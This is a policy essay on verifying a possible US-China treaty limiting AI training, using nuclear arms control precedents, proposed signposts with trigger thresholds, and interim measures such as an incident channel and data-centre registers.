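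Russia used the tests to exploit a gap in the rules. It fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test looked permissible on its own, so only an analyst who connected them would see that the missile was banned. An AI developer could try something similar by splitting one large training run into several that each stayed below the limit. To detect this, verifiers would need to track the model's weights from one run to the next.

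American agencies did make the connection, and the delay came afterwards:

- **2008:** The United States identified worrying activity.
- **2011:** Officials began telling members of Congress.
- **2013:** The United States raised the issue with Russia.
- **2014:** It accused Russia publicly.
- **2016:** Russia deployed the missile.
- **2019:** The United States left the treaty.

An article in The Moscow Times (2019) setting out the American case says that the United States raised the missile with Russian officials more than thirty times. Russia denied that the missile could fly beyond 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers, but American and NATO officials stayed away, and the display could not have shown the missile's range.

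The American government had reasons for what looks like a clear failure to respond in time. It wanted to save the treaty, and Defense Secretary James Mattis said the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Under an AI treaty, governments would have to decide much faster, often without knowing whether a violation gave a significant advantage. The MIRI draft's deadlines deal with part of this problem by limiting how long an accused state can take to answer, but they don't limit how long other states can take to make an accusation, which took five years in the Russian case.

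### Control and containment: the A.Q. Khan network

In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company, where he had access to designs for uranium centrifuges. He took copies home and used them to help build a bomb for Pakistan, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. From 1987 his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. The treaty system relied on governments to control such technology within their borders and on exporters' rules to keep it from everyone else.

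Khan's network bought what it needed from ordinary businesses in several countries. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts and later said that it hadn't known what they were for. American and British agencies had watched the network for several years before October 2003, when they had a ship carrying those parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Kelley writes that Western agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the network but were surprised to learn that the network had also supplied drawings for a nuclear bomb. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and foreign investigators never got to question him directly.

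The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by non-state groups, control exports and secure sensitive materials. The resolution binds countries that never joined the relevant treaties, including Pakistan. A committee reviews the reports that governments submit, but it has no inspectors. The resolution sets no penalties for a government that passes weak laws or ignores the laws it has.

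A similar resolution on AI could help with containment, because it would oblige countries outside the treaty to regulate their chips and developers. The United States and China could propose one together, though Russia, Britain or France could veto it. It would work best where governments were willing to control their companies, and worst where outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had lost control or were involved, as in Pakistan. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) concludes from the Khan network and Iran's secret work that passive inspections need support from open-source intelligence and data analysis. That seems right for smuggled chips, which leave shipping and payment records like centrifuge parts do. These methods are less useful against someone who sends model weights or training code over the internet.

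### Cases where verification worked

The INF Treaty was a success for most of its life. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. One of its inspection arrangements addressed a problem similar to the workload problem. The treaty allowed a Soviet factory at Votkinsk to assemble the SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* how about thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched everything that left it. They measured large containers and could X-ray some of them. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

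From the 1990s, the START treaties extended inspections to long-range nuclear weapons. Each side told the other where its missiles were and gave each missile a unique identifier, and inspectors checked samples by simple methods such as counting and measuring. Baker points out that the superpowers also disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases. This weakens the objection that no government would register its data centres because the register could serve as a target list. However, unlike data centres, missiles in hardened silos or on submarines could survive an attack well enough to deter one.

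These inspections worked partly because the treaty partners could tell the missiles apart. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a survey of this literature, Hickey draws on the INF Treaty to argue that states should likewise make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish. One way to do this would be to run inference in separate buildings with connections too slow for training.

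South Africa secretly built seven nuclear devices, dismantled them by 1991, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year and disclosed the programme in 1993. The government cooperated willingly and let the IAEA visit any site it asked to see. Kelley, the only weapons engineer on the team, investigated the weapons in about 30 days of fieldwork, but reconciling the uranium records took hundreds of working days. The IAEA didn't formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. South Africa had destroyed most of its weapons records, which made its account harder to confirm. A government that shut down an AI project would be easier to believe if it kept the logs and checkpoints until inspectors had seen them.

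A state that cooperates with inspectors doesn't always convince its accusers. By 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively, and the IAEA had thoroughly documented that it no longer had a nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. A government that expects its accusers to reject good evidence has less reason to provide it.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because the parties could not agree on inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had wanted to ban all tests, but on seismographs of the time a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The Americans asked for seven on-site inspections a year to resolve doubtful cases, and the Soviets offered at most three. The parties therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without on-site inspections.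 The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but well over a thousand underground tests followed. An AI treaty built this way would ban only training runs that other states could reliably detect, and it would help little if runs too small to detect could produce a dangerous system.

### Challenge inspections and the Uppsala proposal

The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections of suspected sites since 1997, but Baker and colleagues note that none had taken place as of 2021. The IAEA has almost never used its equivalent, the special inspection. Kelley counts two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that the agency has in practice forfeited the right by not using it.

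In a June 2026 proposal published by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria is the obvious example, since it used chemical weapons after joining the convention and had Russia's protection. But the proposal gives no figures for the claim, and the record can't confirm it, because states haven't requested challenge inspections of countries without patrons either.

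Other explanations are also plausible. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and an inspection that finds nothing could clear a guilty state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it, so a patron can't veto one alone, but it can still punish the accuser in other ways.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international inspectorate so that inspections would not depend on one state accusing another. Its monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Anomalies, state requests and routine visits to the largest sites would lead to on-site inspections. A sufficiently suspicious computing pattern would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The design draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from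 1959 to 2015. In those treaties, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly.

With an automatic trigger, officials could no longer delay for five years before raising a concern. But false alarms would become more serious, because each could send foreign inspectors into a sensitive data centre. The network is also easier to deceive than the one that inspired it, which detects nuclear explosions, because a state can't stop the shock wave from a large explosion but can order a utility to falsify electricity data. The trigger would achieve little in a treaty that kept MIRI's consensus rule, since the United States or China could still refuse the inspection without another state's backing.

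Staffing would also be difficult. By the Uppsala group's figures, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### What the record leaves out

Baker found that the strongest inspection systems in each branch of nuclear arms control have had no known major failures, and that they caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A system that detected only 37% of violations would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. More importantly, a violation nobody discovered would appear in the record as compliance.

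The violations we know about are also an unusual sample. Iraq lost a war, the Soviet Union collapsed, and South Africa was preparing to end white minority rule. Historians know much less about the secrets of governments that stayed in power and never had to open their files, and an AI treaty would mostly have to verify compliance by governments of that kind.

The known cases could also make verification look worse than it is. Failures like Iraq's become famous, but when a government decides not to cheat because it expects inspectors to catch it, that decision rarely leaves any public trace.

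The historical record is also skewed because it leaves out agreements that states never signed. If Coe and Vaynman are right, states mostly sign treaties when they can verify compliance without exposing too much, so existing treaties cover the easier cases. The 1963 test ban has a good compliance record partly because it left out the tests that were hardest to verify. For these reasons, it would be a mistake to apply past treaties' success rate to AI. The cases are more useful for showing how verification can fail.

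### How much carries over to AI

Baker argues that, with preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale AI training could become no worse than those nuclear negotiators managed. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to start a limited inspection system that they could expand later. He points out that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. Much of the engineering he called for in 2023 remains unfinished.

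*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more skeptical, arguing that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what models can do, but a weaker one to a limit on chips or FLOP, which inspectors can at least partly measure.

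Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA also developed "information barriers", machines that check a secret object and reveal only whether it passes, much like the proposed replay facilities for AI. They were meant to let inspectors verify material from warheads without learning the warheads' design. Kelley reports that the parties declared the project a success and never used it. The United States and Russia might have accepted the remaining loopholes when inspecting each other, but they judged the risk too great with inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons. This favours having American and Chinese inspectors check each other's AI models, at least at first, over the international inspectorate that the Uppsala group proposes.

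Speed is the hardest thing to carry over:

| Case | Violation began | Other governments learned of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Early 1920s | By 1926 | Allies withdrew inspectors in 1927 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Early 1970s | 1979 (suspicion), 1989 (scale) | Yeltsin ordered a halt in 1992 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Early 1980s | 1991, for most of it | UN inspectors dismantled it in the 1990s |
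| Khan network's sales | 1987 | About 2000 | Ship diverted in 2003 |
| 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s | 2008 | United States left the treaty in 2019 |

Even the quickest detection took around three years, while 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the older programmes had to build factories and develop weapons. A secret AI project would also need time to gather chips, staff and electricity, and other governments might notice it in those months or years. But a government that misused a declared data centre would need almost no preparation. The closest precedent is Votkinsk, where inspectors stationed continuously at the gate could catch a banned missile on its way out.

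## Signposts that the assumptions are failing

The United States noticed worrying activity around Russia's 9M729 missile in 2008 but didn't raise it with Russia until 2013. Officials had no rule for how much evidence should make them act, so they could always wait for more. Parties to an AI treaty could reduce the risk of such a delay by choosing signposts before signing and agreeing what they would do when a reading crossed a set level.

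### What makes a signpost useful

Outsiders have to be able to observe a signpost without relying on the government it concerns. It also has to move early:

warning time > time to agree on a response + time to carry it out

Finding a finished forbidden model comes too late to serve as a warning, because the assumption has already failed by then. Warnings may need to come years ahead. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that sensors for chip activity would take one to three years to design and install. If replacing them took as long, a treaty that relied on such sensors would need at least that much warning that they were becoming useless.

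A good signpost is also much more likely to appear when an assumption is failing than when it is sound. By this standard, a government's willingness to sign a treaty is weak evidence either way. Even if Dodge and Hochberg's paper for the National Institute for Public Policy is right that China would sign intending to cheat, honest governments would sign too.

The parties should agree on the threshold for each signpost, and on the response to crossing it, before they know which of them a reading will embarrass. After a bad reading, a government that has invested in the treaty will look for reasons to dismiss it, and one that wants to leave will treat any bad reading as decisive.

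### Two indicators for each assumption

None of the three draft treaties requires a specific response to any reading. In the table, "sourced" marks a number already used for another purpose, such as the training limit set by Scher and colleagues. Another sourced number comes from *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a plan by the start-up Lucid Computing for testing verification equipment. "Illustrative" marks a number with no source, included only to show what a usable trigger might look like.

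| Assumption | Indicator | Latest reading | Level that should trigger a change of plan | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Share of AI chips not traced to an owner | About 22% | Sourced: 1.5% once a register is complete, the share the AI Futures Project expects to stay hidden | A joint registry, using chipmakers' records |
| Visibility | Largest known training run over the open internet | About 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Sourced: 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban in the MIRI draft | Independent researchers |
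| Workload | Error in estimating computing from power on a live cluster | No result yet from Lucid's testbed | Sourced: above 10%, Lucid's own target | The testbed's red team |
| Workload | Attack tests of systems that re-run declared work | Not started | Illustrative: none finished by the end of 2027 | National AI institutes |
| Timing | Days from alarm to agreed response in a joint exercise | No known exercise | Illustrative: more than 14 | Both governments |
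| Timing | Yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed capability | 3-fold to 60-fold, depending on method | Illustrative: above 10-fold for two years by one method | Independent researchers |
| Control | Days from a developer's discovery of an incident to its notice to the affected government | 10 to 40, for OpenAI's agent in Australia | Sourced: 15, California's usual reporting deadline | Regulators in each country |
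| Control | Binding domestic limit on training | None in the United States; China's rules cover public services | Illustrative: either country lacks one a year after signing | Foreign lawyers and diplomats |
| Containment | Lag of the best open-weight model | Three to nine months | Illustrative: under three months for a year | AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI |
| Containment | AI chips made each year outside the treaty | At least 155,000 H100-equivalents if China stays out | Illustrative: 8,000 | Intelligence agencies, customs |

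Two signposts have already passed their thresholds, at least nominally. One is the quantity of chips for which *How to Catch a GPU* found no known owner, though a register would probably identify many of them. The other is chip production outside the treaty, which is too high only if China doesn't join. Governments should make acceptable levels of both a condition for signing, since otherwise the warning signs would already be present when the treaty was signed.

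Scattered training is close to its trigger of 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute used in the largest such run grew about eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate the record would have doubled again by about September 2026, reaching the trigger.

The illustrative levels follow from the earlier breakout estimates. Fourteen days is about half the time that 100,000 H100s need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a treaty banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP because danger began at 10²⁶. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, that hundredfold safety margin would be gone in two years.

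Each trigger also needs its own response. If scattered training passed 10²⁴ FLOP, more sensors in large data centres would do little good, and governments would get more from purchase records and whistleblower protection. If a joint exercise took a month, the parties would need simpler decision-making rules rather than better sensors.

### Who is building verification equipment

Progress in verification research is a useful signpost because much of the work is public and governments can speed it up with money. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that the whole field needed funding, pilot programmes and attempts by skilled attackers to break its results. As of late 2026, the field has some of each, on a very small scale.

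In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people on verifying AI treaties and calls it the first of its kind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, initiated it. The participants mostly agreed that the first things to build were devices that engineers could add to existing data centres and a secure cluster for checking declared work. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money. The participants also found essentially no community working on treaty verification in mainland China, which is a serious gap because Chinese officials would have to trust the equipment.

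The same few organisations recur in this research. Kimpson tested current sensors using an H200 and probes from Amodo Design, a British hardware firm, with support from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Researchers at MIRI and RAND wrote much of the rest. The number of papers has grown. In June 2026 alone, Cankaya and colleagues published their design for recording network traffic, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) described how to check inference by exact replay. But published methods still need much more work before they become devices that an inspector could install.

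Government support is mostly still a proposal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a verification consortium co-led by CAISI, shared hardware for testing, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo's proposed precedent is Project Vela, the American programme that developed ways to detect nuclear tests. A first DARPA contract for AI verification would be a clear sign that the government was beginning to support it in a similar way.

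### Two pilots on real hardware

Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s. Network taps record the traffic, and a method called DiFR checks whether the declared model produced the recorded answers, allowing for small rounding differences between runs of the same model.

Lucid Computing is adding equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute, which uses the servers for its own work. The system is supposed to verify where the chips are, whether their activity matches a declared list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. The institute will plan and run attacks on the system without showing Lucid the test plan in advance. Both sides agree on publication rules before testing begins, so Lucid can't withhold a bad result. Lucid hopes to have an attacked and repaired system within 18 months, which probably means early 2028.

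This is the right kind of test, but its targets are modest. A 10% error at a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 10,000 of them, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in three days. Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Lucid says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

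Lucid also reports grades from Amodo's running status review of the technology for re-running declared work. The algorithms have advanced significantly. Replay server security, results reporting, safe installation of network taps, and physical security and audits are all "not on track", and attack tests haven't started. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field it grades, but a firm looking for support has reason to report both progress and gaps. The pattern is plausible anyway, because a few researchers can improve an algorithm, while a secure facility needs funding and construction.

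### Whether the promised dates are being met

The 2025 reports gave few dates. Harack and colleagues thought that verifying rules on data centre computing appeared possible "within a few years" of serious effort, which is too vague to check against a calendar. Baker and colleagues listed the unsolved problems without saying how long each would take. The most detailed forecasts are the ones Scher and Thiergart published in November 2024:

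| Technology | Estimated time | Window | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors for chip activity | 1–3 years | November 2025–2027 | Probes tested on single chips |
| Location checks by signal delay | 2–4 years | November 2026–2028 | In use on some Nvidia chips; keys unproven against a state |
| Re-running parts of declared work | 1–5 years | November 2025–2029 | Pilot on one rack |
| FlexHEG devices | 2–5 years | November 2026–2029 | Concept or early prototype |
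| Data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years | November 2025–2030 | Server security not on track |

None of these windows has closed. The ranges are so wide that almost no outcome before late 2027 could contradict them, so they are poor signposts. Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in the figures and called their assumptions very optimistic, because they had imagined political will like that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

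One narrower estimate, that engineers could design and test a FlexHEG device for existing chips in under two years, has expired. By November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a successful test of such a device against a well-equipped attacker. But governments never made the effort that the estimate assumed, so the missed date is better evidence of neglect than of technical infeasibility.

The shortage of people may matter more than any single date. Scher and Thiergart rated a technology as moderately feasible if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve its remaining problems in a year. The Berkeley workshop had about 40 attendees, not all of them engineers, and a group that size might need up to five years to do that much work on one technology. The job is also growing. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips that might need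 sensors. *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million, although the two figures may use different definitions.

### The dispute over readiness

Scher and Thiergart concluded that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which wrote a 2024 assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, is much less confident. In October 2026 he told Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates* that "today we do not have the verification technology" to be sure that China had stopped.

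They largely agree on the technology, since Scher and Thiergart also thought that most methods needed years of research. Their optimism comes from forms of access that don't require tamper-proof chips. They thought governments could set up a register of chip owners and inspect chip factories within a year, and jointly monitor what enters and leaves data centres within two.

Harris and his brother and co-founder, Edouard, expect an AI incident with a large death toll, perhaps a month-long power cut that kills two million people, followed by direct talks between Trump and Xi. Such a disaster might create the political will that Scher and Thiergart assume, but it wouldn't allow years for testing equipment. To shorten the wait, Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a design that engineers could build from parts already on sale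 and install in weeks or months.

Whether inspectors could verify an emergency deal depends largely on what it forbids. If it shut down all large AI data centres, inspectors could confirm that the known ones had stopped by checking their power supply or by looking at chips removed from their racks. Hidden sites would remain a problem. If the deal let existing AI services continue, inspectors would need the workload checks that Amodo's review says are not on track. Harris's objection therefore holds for a deal that preserves most uses of AI, but it is weaker against a temporary shutdown.

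The Harris brothers also interviewed leading arms control negotiators. Shapira summarises the conclusion of their post, *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*, as no treaty if the status quo continues. Jeremie Harris himself calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Better sensors wouldn't resolve this political objection. The objection doesn't rule out an agreement between leaders that doesn't go to the Senate, like the Iran nuclear deal, although a later president could abandon it just as easily.

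The Berkeley workshop reached no consensus on how far proven verification equipment would change leaders' minds about a deal. In nuclear arms control, the superpowers mostly counted missiles and launchers, and they never used the machines that scientists later developed for checking warheads. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* therefore overstates the history when it argues that rivals could agree on nuclear limits only after engineers built the technology to count warheads and identify their purpose. There may be time to find out whether working equipment would make an AI deal more likely, since Asia Society expects the American and Chinese governments to need at least one or two years of talks. It also doubts that a single arms control treaty will emerge from them.

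### How much a missed deadline should count

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that states will be able to verify a training limit at large data centres by the end of 2030. Lucid's 18 months then pass without a system that has survived attack. The size of the update depends on how likely a miss was in each case:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a miss if verification is on course ÷ chance of a miss if it isn't)

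Hardware projects often run late even when the idea is sound, so this illustration assumes a 50% chance of a missed deadline if verification is on course and an 80% chance if it isn't. A miss would then lower the probability that verification is on course from 40% to about 29%. The calculation multiplies the prior odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, which gives new odds of 0.42.

Meeting the deadline would be stronger evidence than a delay, because it is less expected. The chance of meeting it is 50% if verification is on course and 20% otherwise, so success would raise the odds that verification is on course to 1.67, a probability of about 63%.

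A second, independent miss would lower the 29% to about 21%. If the parties had agreed to change plans below 25%, they would act after the second miss but not the first. But if both projects are late because they can't hire the same few engineers, the misses aren't independent, and the second would add little evidence.

The reason for a miss can matter more than the miss. Suppose instead that the red team finds a flaw nobody can repair, and that the chance of this was 10% if verification was on course and 40% if it was not. The original 40% probability that verification is on course would then fall to about 14%. A flaw that Lucid repairs is no cause for alarm, since the purpose of the test is to find flaws.

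One missed deadline won't settle the dispute over readiness either. With the same likelihoods, an optimist's estimate would fall from 80% to 71%, and a sceptic's from 10% to about 6%.

### False triggers

An indicator can cross its threshold even when nothing has changed. In April 2026, Epoch AI made a bookkeeping correction of about a million H100-equivalents, which could have registered as a million chips appearing or vanishing under a badly written rule. If ten indicators each have a 5% chance of a false crossing in a year, and the errors are independent, at least one will cross falsely in about 40% of years.

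Requiring confirmation from a second independent measurement with the same error rate would cut this to about 2.5%, but it would also miss more real crossings. If each measurement catches 80% of them, both together catch only 64%. That may be acceptable for a slow indicator such as the open-weight lag, because another reading will arrive in a few months. It is too risky for a possible breakout, so a single alarm there should start an inspection immediately, and confirmation should be required only before sanctions.

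Cankaya describes a similar problem inside the verification system. When a record fails to match, the cause could be cheating, a random hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. He expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even one harmless fault per million would produce an investigation every day. If verifiers treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they got used to dismissing mismatches, a cheater could pass off a violation as a fault.

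His design relies on a condition from cryptography, under which cheating is not worthwhile if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

A believable excuse makes punishment less likely. If verifiers detect 90% of violations but can show that only 30% of those were deliberate, the chance of punishment is 27%. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to catalogue common faults during trials and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. He does not specify the steps and asks specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological verification for help.

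### Indicators that states can manipulate

A government that wanted to keep a treaty in force while cheating could falsify electricity records, leave chips off a register or hold back a strong open-weight model so that open models seemed further behind the frontier. One that wanted an excuse to leave could distort the same evidence to make the treaty look unworkable. It could also refuse to fund verification research and then cite the lack of technology as proof that no treaty could work. Anyone using research progress as a signpost should therefore also track spending, because slow progress suggests a hard problem only if the research is well funded.

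Readings are harder to fake when someone with different interests also holds a record. China and Malaysia each record the trade between them, which is how analysts noticed the mismatch in server shipments. Satellite images and tests by foreign institutes have the same advantage. For the control assumption, a developer can easily shorten a delay that is counted from the day it says it discovered an incident, because it chooses that date. Regulators would need access to its internal logs to verify it.

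Attack tests can miss methods that a state has developed in secret. Cankaya points out that a state could build a replica of the verification system, practise against it, and then use only the attacks that worked reliably. A red team's failure to break a device would therefore be weaker evidence than its success. Verification may also be stronger than it appears, because Baker and colleagues worked from unclassified material and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public record suggests. Governments could reduce both problems by letting their classified teams attack the public pilots and report only whether they succeeded, though a government planning to cheat would still have a strong reason to withhold its best attack.

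## Interim arrangements that need less verification

Signposts can show governments that an assumption is failing, but this is little use to a government with nothing to fall back on. Dewar's method therefore calls for hedging actions prepared in advance. Several possible hedges for an AI treaty already exist in a weak form. Each avoids at least one of the five assumptions, but they protect against less than a treaty would.

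### The US-China incident channel

The least demanding arrangement is a promise to tell the other side when an AI system does something dangerous, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack. Governments can keep this promise without counting chips or knowing what the chips are doing, so it doesn't rely on the visibility or workload assumptions. It still depends on the control assumption, because a government can't report an incident that its developers have kept from it.

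American officials proposed the idea in New York in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day.

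*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official texts, which differ slightly. The White House wrote that the two countries had established the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese government wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would meet "in" November. Both governments wrote only that the countries had agreed to establish the incident channel.

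Bessent said in a 10 November speech that the dialogue would continue in Shenzhen, where he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push* reports that just before the summit, people familiar with the discussions confirmed that the channel was not yet operating and did not explain the delay. Senior officials were still relying mostly on direct contact with each other.

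When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that the White House had not yet published its own account. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military action autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions the channel opening, so it probably still wasn't operating in late November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

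The pledge Bessent described is broader than the two countries' 2024 agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outside observer can't tell whether an officer studied a target or approved a computer's suggestion in two seconds.

The two governments also have to decide which incidents to report. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that both sides of the Cold War hotline knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but there is no shared definition of an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted there, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down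 a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have triggered a notice under Triolo's test but not under Chan's.

American officials might also have little to report. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. It adds that the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

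The other government also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test calls would be an easy way to build that habit.

### What confidence-building measures can do

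War on the Rocks describes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that helps rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. Such measures don't limit anyone's AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement.

The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two countries added permanent risk reduction centres in 1987 and extended their role to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, but it gave Obama no way to make Putin comply.

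AI makes some misunderstandings more likely. In spring 2026, during American military operations against Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI brought the United States and China close to war, according to War on the Rocks. A quick call might expose that kind of error. It would help less if a government ordered an attack and then blamed a runaway AI agent, because the other side would still need evidence from inside the developer's systems to check that claim.

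Governments can also learn from a confidence-building measure when a partner stops following it. If China usually reported incidents within days and then stopped, American officials would have a reason to look more closely. But a government loses little by abandoning such a measure. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

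### Agreements limited to what governments can check now

A data-centre register would list each country's large sites, with their owners, power supply and number of chips. If it covered only sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, foreign intelligence agencies could probably find most omissions. It wouldn't rely on the workload assumption because it wouldn't record what the chips are doing. It would give both governments an agreed starting count before the stock of chips grows further. But the threshold would exclude smaller clusters, and an owner who stayed just below it could still finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

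Visits to declared sites would test whether the register is accurate. If a country declared 50 sites and gave false chip counts for five, three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 28% chance of including at least one of the five, and ten visits would have a 69% chance. Inspectors could count racks and look at cooling equipment without accessing the model weights, so a government would risk exposing fewer secrets than under a full treaty. Inspectors wouldn't find sites that the government had left off the register, or learn whether a correctly counted site was training a dangerous model.

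Exchanging testing methods requires no inspection and relies on none of the five assumptions, because each side benefits from a better test whether or not the other uses it. The exchange protects against a developer that overlooks a dangerous ability, but not against one that hides it. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and proposes that both countries publish their research on keeping AI systems under control. It argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing in return, since Chinese developers could build the techniques into open-weight models that people everywhere use. This argument seems right for control techniques but is less convincing for test questions, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass.

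Outside evaluators stationed inside a laboratory could see training plans, unreleased models and internal incident reports. They could also read the code and ask staff what a run is for, which would reduce the need for physical sensors to identify the workload. Their presence would also strengthen the control assumption, because the government would learn more than what a company chose to report. However, evaluators at known companies would not help detect a secret government project elsewhere, and a foreign government would have little reason to trust evaluators the company had hired.

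The Center for American Progress reports that an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. It also reports that China's state broadcaster asked in a post whether the United States shouldn't subject its own companies to third-party audits before asking China to restrict models. Letting China help choose the auditors would be a real concession by Washington, but probably an unpopular one.

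### Coalition measures

A coalition can restrict chip exports without the target's consent and without knowing how the target uses the chips it already has. Export controls therefore don't depend on the workload assumption or require the target to control its own developers. They still require the coalition to track chips, which it has done badly. They can lengthen breakout time for a country outside the coalition, but they don't limit the coalition's own companies, which currently build the most capable models.

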